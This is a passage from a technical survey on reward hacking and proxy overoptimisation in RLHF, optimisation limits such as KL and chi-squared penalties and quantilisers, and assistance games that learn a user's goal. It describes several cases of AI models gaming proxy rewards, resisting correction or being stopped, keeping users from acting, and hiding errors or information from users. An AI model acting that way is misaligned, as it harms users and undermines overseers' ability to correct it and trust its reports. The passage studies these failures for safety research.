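The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a feature that raters liked but that doesn't make a reply better. The third reply has a lot of this feature, but the base policy rarely produces that reply. Reward and acceptability therefore have a correlation of 0.88 under the base policy, and nothing looks wrong with the reward model.

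With the usual penalty, RLHF multiplies each reply's share by e^(r/β) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. A smaller β means more optimisation pressure.

| Penalty β | Share of the third reply | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 82% |
| 0.035 | 7% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 55% |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 40% |

Early training mainly replaces the second reply with the first, which helps the user. Once the second reply is almost gone, the reward can rise only if training replaces the first reply with the third. Each of these replacements raises the reward by 0.02 and lowers acceptability by 0.5.

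Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between replies, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. They measured distance from the base policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the usual RLHF penalty also uses. It is the average of ln(reply's probability under the trained policy / its probability under the base policy) over replies the trained policy gives.

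If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true score:

best of n replies: true score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. In the first method, the language model writes n replies and the reward model picks one, which gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, picking the best of 6 replies gives a true score of 0.74, the best of 150 gives 1.00, and the best of 22,000 gives 0.75. Almost all of the replies added after the first 6 therefore lower the true score. Gao and his colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

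Simple regressional failure can't explain the fall in the true score, because with well-behaved noise the true score keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. A developer can also improve the measure, since larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, the reward models did little better than guessing.

Later experiments found that the true score also peaks and then declines under other kinds of training. Some methods learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits those too. Correcting for one known flaw, a preference for long answers, did not remove the decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained with rubrics, which are checklists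 of what a good answer contains. On hard medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

Some imperfect proxies never cause a decline. A reward model that gives every reply 5 points too many still ranks them correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that picking the best of n replies under such a proxy can't systematically lower the true score. Errors do harm when they favour the outputs that optimisation selects.

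### Why the path turns, and when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues explain the decline with geometry. For each situation an assistant can be in and each action it can take there, they record how often a policy takes that action in that situation, giving less weight to later steps. These numbers make up the policy's occupancy measure, which defines a point in a space with many dimensions. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

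Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the goal's direction is less than 90° from the proxy's, the true reward rises too. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid and can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lead away from the goal. Each new face bends the path further from the proxy's direction, so harm becomes more likely as the pressure increases.

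This leads to a rule for stopping. Let φ be the angle between the path and the proxy, and let θ be the largest angle the developer believes could separate the proxy from the goal. In the worst case the goal is φ + θ away from the path, and the true reward can fall only if that exceeds 90°. The developer should therefore stop as soon as

proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

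If θ is 30° and the reward vector has length 1, the threshold is 0.5. When the first face turns the path 40° from the proxy, each unit of distance adds 0.77 to the proxy reward, so training continues. When the next face turns the path to 65°, the gain drops to 0.42 and training stops, because the path could now be 95° from the goal.

The rule prevented every decline in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops training as soon as performance on any goal within θ would start to fall, even though performance on almost all the others would still be rising. About four-fifths of the experiments had no decline to prevent. The loss was smaller when θ was small, but a developer who sets θ too low loses the guarantee. The researchers recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is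 essential.

Applying the rule to a language model would also require estimating its occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. A developer can more easily save copies of the model during training and keep the one with the best true score. This requires measuring the true score, because the proxy score doesn't show when the true score starts to fall. In the medical run, the proxy score was still climbing long after step 240.

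### A guarantee based on the base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains that developers trust a proxy because it tracks the true goal under normal behavior. For example, average speed seems a good measure of traffic flow because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. The paper therefore calls a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r, greater than zero, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Outside those situations and actions, the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount.

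They then define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. This definition is narrower than that of Skalse and colleagues, who compare every pair of policies and so find that almost any proxy is hackable. It also excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1, because they correlate negatively with the true reward.

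The next step is to measure how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy. For each situation and action, we take the ratio of how often it occurs under the trained policy to how often it occurs under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) is the average of this ratio over what the trained policy does, minus 1. It is zero if nothing has changed, and infinite if the assistant does something the base policy never does.

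With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, the theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The true reward has one part that moves with the proxy and another that is unrelated to it. Raising the proxy improves the first part. The change in behaviour may damage the second, and χ² limits how much. For r = 0.8, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.6, which gives these results:

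| Proxy gain | χ² | Calculation | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | (1.5 − 1.2) / 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 1.7 | 9 | (1.7 − 1.8) / 0.8 | None |

The last policy has the best proxy score and might still beat the base policy, but the developer no longer has any assurance that it does.

In the example with three replies, the theorem's guarantee is quite close to the true figure. At β = 0.035, it guarantees that at least 83% of replies are acceptable, and 86% actually are. At β = 0.01, it guarantees 78.2%, and the true figure is 78.4%. At β = 0.005, χ² has reached 23 and the theorem no longer gives a guarantee.

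Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a training objective: the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². A proxy with a stronger correlation needs a smaller penalty. But the developer must know the correlation r, and a few rare replies can change it a lot. A developer who judges 50 random replies from the base policy in the example could easily miss the third kind, just as a small sample of conversations could miss the 2% of susceptible users. From the first two kinds alone, the developer would estimate a correlation of exactly 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

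### What the penalties achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several penalties in simulations that included the insulin and pandemic tasks Pan and colleagues used. They also tested RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Higher scores are better, and the glucose scores are in thousands.

| Policy | RLHF | Glucose control | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
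| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| χ² penalty on visited states and actions | Same as on actions | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | Not tested | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In RLHF, any penalty was far better than none. χ² beat KL by only 0.13, and the KL results varied by about twice that between runs. These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A developer who can't see the true reward might choose a worse strength.

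Part of the benefit may come from stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as ending training early, although they warned that this could depend on their training settings. The unpenalised score of 9.16 comes from a policy trained well past its peak.

There is still a good theoretical reason to prefer χ². Suppose the base policy produces a particular nonsense reply once in a million replies, and training raises this to 5% of replies while leaving the rest in proportion. The KL divergence is only about 0.5, roughly the same as for picking the best of three or four replies, while χ² is about 2,500. KL takes the logarithm of the ratio between each reply's new and old probabilities, so it is barely sensitive to whether a reply has become a thousand or fifty thousand times more common.

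A model can get much worse even while its KL divergence stays small. In *Better Call Reward*, a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test cases fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. That test is small, but accuracy on a larger set of 320 was 43 percentage points lower after training than before, even though the true reward recorded during training had looked flat.

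### Small changes over many steps

The glucose results matter most for assistants that carry out long tasks. Penalising changes in the insulin policy's actions prevented disaster but never beat the base policy. Penalising changes in how often the policy gave each dose in each state (the patient's condition) achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Penalising only changes in how often each state occurred achieved about 61%.

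The proxy rewarded saving money on insulin, so the trained policy gave slightly less at each step. Every dose looked close to what the base policy would have given, but the reductions accumulated until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions compares the two policies' doses in the same situation, so it does not account for the patient now being in situations that used to be rare.

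An agent booking a trip in 50 steps could fail in the same way. Suppose the base policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of acting without a needed confirmation, and training raises this to 2%. The two policies could still act identically about 98% of the time at any step, but the chance of at least one unconfirmed action over all 50 steps rises from 5% to 64%.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on actions alone can guarantee an improvement when a task takes many steps. For a chatbot trained on single replies, limiting actions is equivalent to limiting both actions and the situations they lead to, which may explain why the usual penalty has worked reasonably well there. They expected the two limits to differ once developers trained agents on long conversations and tool use.

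Limiting visited states is harder than limiting actions, because a developer can read the probability of an action directly from the model but has to estimate how often the model reaches each state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, then use its output to calculate the ratio of how often each policy visits a state. The limit is therefore only as reliable as that network.

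### Choosing at random from the best

Quantilisers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, limit optimisation without a penalty. A quantiliser ranks by proxy score the outputs the base policy might produce, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. An inbox assistant with q = 0.1 would choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of the plans it would ordinarily consider.

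A quantiliser makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. If 1 in 1,000 of the base policy's plans would delete something important and q is 0.1, at most 1 in 100 of the quantiliser's plans will, even if the proxy gives all the bad plans the highest scores. In that case, an assistant that looked for the highest-scoring plan would choose a bad one every time.

For a quantiliser, χ² is 1/q − 1, so the theorem can help to choose q. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. The theorem then guarantees a true gain of about 0.25 standard deviations for keeping the top half, 0.30 for the top 30%, and 0.25 for the top fifth, but it guarantees no gain for the top tenth.

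Long tasks can be riskier if the assistant quantilises each step separately instead of the complete plan. With q = 0.5, quantilising the complete plan makes a bad plan at most twice as likely, but quantilising each of ten steps separately can make a bad sequence up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely.

### Training against every plausible goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward could be any function with a correlation of r with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions, which they can calculate for any policy. With the same units as before, this leads to a new guarantee:

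true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

The last term has changed. The earlier theorem penalised all movement away from the base policy, including the movement that raised the proxy. Subtracting the squared proxy gain leaves only the movement that could have damaged something unrelated to the proxy. For r = 0.8, the first two policies in the earlier table now have guarantees of 0.8 and 0.41, and the third still has none. The first figure is exact because all of that policy's movement raised the proxy.

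A second version of the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. The worst-case weights then show the developer which features the policy neglects. This version did less well when the researchers tested it on features missing from the proxy, and proxies are often flawed because they omit a feature.

In five simulated tasks, both versions had better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues wherever the researchers applied them, and were competitive on the true reward. The worst-case advantage is unsurprising, since the new method optimises for worst-case results. Part of the improvement came from training the second network more thoroughly. In the original method it was trained too little, so some policies still visited situations that the base policy never reached.

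Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose r either. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was r = 0.9 for glucose control and r = 0.3 for traffic. The set of plausible goals also stays fixed during training, whereas an assistant in an assistance game would narrow it by learning from the user.

### Is a limit worth what it costs?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation because the stated objective always differs from what people want, and training with finite data, computing power and model size never fully achieves even that objective. Nobody can express the true goal mathematically, so nobody can work out in advance when these errors will start to make further optimisation harmful. The paper adds that a strongly optimised agent may learn to resist correction, which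 would prevent developers from repairing the damage later. It proposes stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's size.

Someone who can't locate the breaking point can't tell how large the margin should be. The correlated-proxies theorem partly solves this problem by replacing the breaking point with a correlation that developers can estimate from ordinary behaviour. This makes the limit less arbitrary, but developers still need to look for rare failures, because the estimate can miss the rare cases that matter, as the example with three replies showed.

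The evidence for restricting model size is mixed. In simulations by Pan and colleagues, larger policies sometimes exploited a faulty proxy that smaller ones did not. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their true scores peaked at almost the same distance from the base policy. The larger model was better overall, so using the smaller one would have reduced quality without preventing much overoptimisation.

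Any limit can also sacrifice useful capability. In the pandemic simulation, training with even the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the improvement available from the true reward. If an inbox assistant is kept close to a mediocre base policy, its user may see little benefit from the training.

Gans points out that heavy optimisation also reduces a model's capability. A model trained hard for one balance of qualities mostly produces replies with that balance, and becomes less useful to people who want a different one. An inbox assistant trained hard to write brief digests may no longer be able to write a detailed one. Gans suggests keeping the model able to write many kinds of reply and choosing among several drafts when the user's preference is known. That takes extra time and computing power for every request, and where a developer can't spare them, Gans recommends a stronger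 penalty.

The objection that limits preserve the base policy's faults is harder to answer. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as hacking only if it does worse than the base policy, so a policy that is just as bad doesn't count. A penalty can even discourage improvement. Suppose the base policy asks the user about only 1% of doubtful messages, and the developer wants an assistant that always asks. For that decision alone, the change has a χ² of 99. With r = 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by about 6 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any benefit, although the user plainly wants the change.

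The developer can fix such faults first by training the base policy on examples of an assistant that asks, then measuring all further change from that new base. This works for known faults. For the rest, the right limit depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The user can ignore a poor digest, so the developer can optimise digests fairly hard and see what happens. Sending and deleting mail are harder to undo, so a cautious limit on them is worth some lost performance.

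## Leaving the goal open and learning it from the user

An assistant under any of these limits still pursues the proxy, though less aggressively. It could instead treat the proxy as evidence about what the user wants, stay unsure about the rest, and learn more from the user as it works.

### A stated goal as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer never thinks of lava, so the reward gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into it. Their remedy is for the robot to work out which goals could have led the engineer to write this reward, given the terrain the engineer had in mind. They assume that

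probability of choosing a proxy, given the true goal ∝ e^(β × true reward the proxy earns in the expected environment)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β means a designer who makes fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, given the proxy.

Suppose an inbox owner finds 20 mailing-list messages in March's mail, all of them newsletters, and writes the rule "archive everything from mailing lists". The assistant considers three goals, equally likely at first: the owner wants all list mail gone, wants it gone unless it has a date on it, or wants to keep it. In March the rule gains 20 minutes under either of the first two goals and loses 20 under the third. If the only alternative is to write no rule, and β is 0.1, an owner with one of the first two goals would write the rule 88% of the time, and an owner with the third would write it 12% of the time.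 After seeing the rule, the assistant assigns the three goals probabilities of 47%, 47% and 6%.

In September, a school starts announcing trips through a mailing list. An assistant that follows the rule literally archives the announcements. The first two goals require different handling of these messages, but the rule fits both equally well because no list mail in March contained dates. The rule makes the third goal unlikely, but this lowers the chance that the owner wants the announcements kept only from 67% to 53%.

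Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated maps. The robot drew a sample of goals that fitted the engineer's reward and chose the route whose lowest score across those goals was highest. It reliably avoided lava when it could observe the terrain types directly, and still avoided it when it had only raw sensor readings and the engineer had never defined a lava category. It did worse when the engineer's reward depended on a classifier that forced every square into a known category. In that case, the robot had to find a formula using the raw readings that reproduced the behaviour this reward led to, and work out how uncertain that formula was. Finding the formula is much easier when the reward is itself a simple formula using the raw readings.

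A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. It can't infer a goal that is missing from its list of possible goals, either. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the possible true rewards needn't be the same as the possible proxies, so the list can include goals the designer can't write down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using the remaining uncertainty well.

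### Sharing the user's reward

A year earlier, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had described a setting in which such questions make sense, now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a user and an assistant. At each step both see the state of the world s, each takes an action, and both receive the same reward,

R(s, user's action, assistant's action; θ)

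The parameter θ stands for the user's goal. The user knows θ, while the assistant starts with only a probability for each value θ might take. The assistant shares the user's reward but doesn't copy the user's desires. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for the owner, not to want some itself.

The shared reward also gives the user a reason to teach, even when the best demonstration is not the best way to do the task. In one of their examples, a person can make two items of office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that took this as expert behaviour would conclude that the person strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one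 of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot learns that the preference is weak and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a planning problem in which the planner can't see part of its situation. The planner keeps a probability for each possible hidden fact, updates these probabilities after every observation, and values an action partly for what it will learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies for this game reduces to solving a POMDP in which the hidden fact is θ. The assistant can choose its actions from the current state and its current probabilities, without keeping the full history. Once a developer has settled on a model of how the user behaves, the assistant's side of the game is a POMDP by itself. Questions need no special rule because the assistant can treat asking as an action and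 the answer as an observation.

### When a question is worth asking

Take one message in the inbox, and let p be the chance that it holds a commitment. As before, clearing a message saves 1 minute and losing a commitment costs 60. A question takes the user half a minute, and the user answers correctly. The assistant then archives the message if it is harmless, which happens with probability 1 − p. On average the three choices are worth

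archive: 1 − 60p

ask: (1 − p) − 0.5 = 0.5 − p

leave in the inbox: 0

| Chance of a commitment | Archive | Ask | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 | Archive |
| 0.5% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | Archive |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 | Ask |
| 5% | −2.00 | 0.45 | 0 | Ask |
| 30% | −17.00 | 0.20 | 0 | Ask |
| 60% | −35.00 | −0.10 | 0 | Leave |

The assistant should archive a message if the probability p that the user wants to keep it is below about 0.85%, ask if p is between there and 50%, and leave the message alone if p is higher. An assistant scored on how many messages it clears would archive every time, because archiving always scores 1 and asking scores at most 1 − p.

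An assistant that couldn't tell the 100 messages in the inbox apart would put each at 5%, ask about all of them, and still gain the user 45 minutes. If it could recognise 80 as harmless, it would archive those and ask about the other 20, gaining the user 85 minutes. That is 5 minutes more than assistant A gained by clearing 80 messages without asking.

A question is more useful when one answer settles several cases. If either all or none of ten messages matter, a single question is worth asking when the probability that they matter is between about 0.085% and 95%. There is a 53% probability that the owner with the mailing-list rule wants the school's announcements kept. The assistant would leave one such message where it is without asking, but it should ask if there are ten.

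All of this depends on the assistant's probabilities being roughly right. If it gives a message a 0.5% chance when the true chance is 5%, it archives the message without asking, and the user loses 2 minutes on average.

### Why it would accept correction

The same arithmetic applies to letting the user stop the assistant. Suppose the assistant is about to archive a message with a 0.5% chance of holding a commitment. If nobody can intervene, archiving is worth 0.70 minutes. If the user sees the planned action and stops it exactly when the message matters, the value rises to 0.995 minutes. An assistant that shares the user's reward therefore gains by leaving the user able to stop it. An assistant scored on cleared messages loses a point each time the user stops it, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped.

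The incentive disappears if the assistant is certain (p = 0), because the user's veto then cannot improve on what the assistant would have done. It also depends on the user's judgement. In this example, if the user misjudges more than about 23% of messages, the assistant would do better by the user's own standard to ignore the veto. Developers who want people to be able to stop an assistant should therefore build in that ability separately, rather than rely on the assistant's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong.

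### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house, but both the person and the assistant can place and break blocks. They share a reward of 1 for every correct change and −1 for every wrong one. The researchers fixed a model of the person, which turned the assistant's task into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). They credit this step to Shah and colleagues (2020).

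Four variants of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built only between 0% and 7% of the house. The reward was noisy because it also depended on what the person did, and early in training, the assistant learned most clearly that blocks placed without knowing the blueprint were usually wrong. It therefore learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses both predictions to compare sequences of moves. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house. The pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the person alone, and the person's actions fell from 200 to 158.

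To make PPO more active, the researchers tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but they warn that with this reward the setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by preventing the person from acting and acting instead. An inbox assistant rewarded only for the messages it clears itself would have a similar incentive to keep its user away from the mail.

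Real people then built the same house with different helpers. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert scored 1.7, and the expert scored 4.0. People also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were most impressed by its response to corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the rest.

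The comparison with imitation is weaker evidence than the ratings suggest. The imitating assistant first practised on 10,000 simulated building sessions, but it had only nine recordings of the expert to copy, so the comparison reveals little about imitation with plentiful data. The researchers didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to single moves in a building game. The task also suits the method unusually well, because a blueprint determined the exact reward for every block during training. A developer of an inbox assistant has no blueprint and would still need a realistic collection of goals and a way to score them.

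### The same idea with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how a conversational assistant could learn its goal from the user, but did not test the idea. The developer would collect written descriptions of many tasks. One language model would be given a task and play the user, while the assistant would receive only that user's messages. At the end of the conversation, another model, also given the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Since the reward comes at the end and the assistant starts out uncertain about the task, it should learn to ask clarifying questions. Deceiving the simulated user wouldn't help, because the judge would still find the task unfinished. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests hidden from the simulated user.

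At least two projects have since tried something similar. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a language model summarises the goals behind real conversations, and a simulated user pursues one of them for up to five turns. The assistant sees only the conversation and learns by reinforcement, with a judge checking its work against the hidden goal. This setup covers most of the proposal. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a partial version, which scores each reply as it comes. A small model (1.5 billion parameters) improved on a benchmark of user requests after this training, whichever simulated user it had practised with.

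In both the proposal and these projects, the hidden goal is a written description, which can leave out the same unstated standards as a request. An assistant that optimises hard for the judge's verdict is still optimising a proxy, though probably a better one than an immediate rating. It has also practised only on simulated users, who may behave differently from real ones.

### Users who teach and users who don't

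To learn a goal from someone's actions, an assistant has to assume something about why people act as they do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much depends on that assumption. In its example, a user and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks and have already stacked two. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot starts out 80% sure that the user wants the second shape, but the user wants the first.

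The user wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that people simply do the task. It expects someone building the first shape to always make this move and someone building the second to make it half the time, so it raises the probability of the first shape from 20% to only 33%. It then puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the user had put a block on top instead, the robot would have become certain of the second shape. If the robot starts out giving the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, no move by the user can stop it from building that shape.

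Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the user is trying to be understood. A user who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, because even a literal robot would be sure what that meant. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the user wants the first shape, and it is right whatever it believed before.

They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in games where every goal has its own signalling action and the user can signal without losing progress on the task. The proof holds in the limit where both user and robot are perfectly rational. Many real tasks don't meet the progress condition, because showing an assistant what one wants takes time. The literal robot's stubbornness also comes partly from the setting, where users can communicate only by placing blocks and can't say "the other one".

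Whether this robot is better also depends on whether users really do signal. If the robot's 80% is accurate across many users, its chances of completing the right shape are these:

| | User just does the task | User tries to signal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Robot that expects signals | 60% | 100% |

The 60% arises because half of the ordinary users who want the second shape happen to start at the side, and the robot interprets this as a signal for the first shape. In this example, the robot that expects signals does better only if more than half of users send them.

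Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the order of these results holds in general. A robot that expects teaching does best with a user who teaches and worst with one who doesn't, and a literal robot falls in between with either user. A wrong assumption about the user therefore does less harm when the robot is literal.

They also used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or penalised. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. The literal robot inferred the tile values more accurately than the teaching-minded one, even from people who were trying to teach, though in that group the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model fit only 70% of those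 people better than the literal model did. But in simulations this mixture explained only a small part of the gap, so people also differ from the model in other ways.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to such concerns that a robot that expects signals is more responsive to the user, and so leaves the user more in control, even if its model is inaccurate. This may be better for a user who knows how the robot interprets them, but for a new user who doesn't, the data support interpreting them literally and asking a question when the answer matters.

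A more accurate model of users' behavior doesn't always help an assistant infer what they want. Milli and Dragan show this with an artificial example, adapted here to an email inbox. The owner wants three of nine messages archived and six kept. The owner deletes two of the three and leaves one unopened, and stars four of the six and leaves two unopened. One model predicts these frequencies exactly. Another errs only in expecting the owner to star a third of the messages worth keeping and leave the rest unopened. If the assistant starts by assuming that a message is equally likely to be worth archiving or keeping, the accurate model gives an unopened message a 50% chance of being worth keeping. The inaccurate model gives it 67%, which happens to be correct because the model's error cancels out the assistant's mistaken starting assumption. Developers should therefore test how well an assistant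 infers goals as well as how well it predicts behavior.

### Learning together over many rounds

Alternatively, the user and the assistant can both learn how to understand each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a user and an assistant who interact for T rounds. In each round, the user has a preference and takes an action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both observe the shared reward. Even with only ten possible preferences, and ten actions each for the user and the assistant, there are 10^20 possible pairs of strategies.

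Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this setting. Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows in proportion to T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two sides agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only as √T. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

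The guarantee is far from practical use. With ten actions on each side, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the shortfall over T rounds is 100 × T^(3/4), which exceeds the total reward available until about 100 million rounds have passed. The researchers think the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be loose, but their assumptions are harder to relax. They assume the assistant sees the true reward after every round, whereas a real assistant would see a rating or a click. They also assume the user follows a learning algorithm that works out a good joint plan and changes it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Finally, the user's preferences may change from round to round but must not react to what the assistant does, which rules out users whose tastes drift towards whatever a recommender shows them.

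### When the assistant sees more than the user

An inbox assistant reads messages that its user hasn't seen, so it could hide information from them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that shares the user's goal would ever do so. In the simplest case, it reveals information instead. The assistant tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a report, the user's best choice is not to run it, which is worth 0. If the assistant turns on error messages, the user runs the experiment only when it will work, and the average value rises to 0.5. By contrast, the booking assistant trained on thumbs-up ratings learned to hide its errors.

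The researchers found three situations in which even a perfectly aligned assistant would withhold something:

- It knows something it can't say. A user asks for a list of software versions, and the assistant, which knows that some won't work with the user's system, leaves those out.
- It wants to learn a preference. Two computers on offer are of the same type, but the assistant makes them look different to see which type the user would pick, so that it can choose alone later.
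- The user makes mistakes. In one example, a user who gets a short summary of two options earns 3.93 on average, and one who gets the full manual earns 3.86, because exact figures make some of the choices look closer.

The first two reasons no longer apply if the user and assistant can talk freely with each other. Emmons and colleagues warn that real communication takes effort and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. Whether hiding something informs or misleads the user also depends on what they know. A user learns more from a shortened list of versions than from the full list, provided they know that the assistant removed the ones that won't work. An inbox assistant should therefore tell its user what rule it uses to archive messages, and it should never invent a choice to test them, since it can ask.

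### Wishes that don't fit on one scale

Assistance games assume that a single reward function describes what the user wants. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that this assumption is itself a false claim about values. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, there is no correct weighting of these values for an assistant to learn by observing the user.

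Engineers usually answer by keeping several objectives separate and discarding only the options that are worse than another option on all of them. Spizzirri replies that this postpones the problem. The assistant must eventually take one action, so it has to apply some hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or refer the decision to a person. Referring every decision doesn't scale, and a person's choice still doesn't establish what they ought to value.

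The objection is weaker than it seems for everyday assistance, because many decisions don't depend on the weights. Suppose the inbox owner can't say whether missing a friend's dinner is as bad as losing 30 minutes or 600. The assistant should then start asking instead of archiving when the chance of a missed dinner reaches a threshold somewhere between 0.08% and 1.7%. Outside that range the choice is clear, and inside it a question takes only half a minute. London and Heidari's test similarly avoids adding up a person's life goals. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor, and aims the argument mainly at autonomous systems that change the world they act in.

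Spizzirri also argues that a specification becomes dangerous when it stops being open to revision, and this applies even to an assistant that manages an inbox. In the 2016 model, the user's goal θ never changes, so an assistant that has become sure of θ has nothing left to learn and no reason to accept correction. A developer can avoid this by making the assistant always assign some probability to the user's goal having changed or never having been on its list of candidate goals.

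### Helping without inferring a goal

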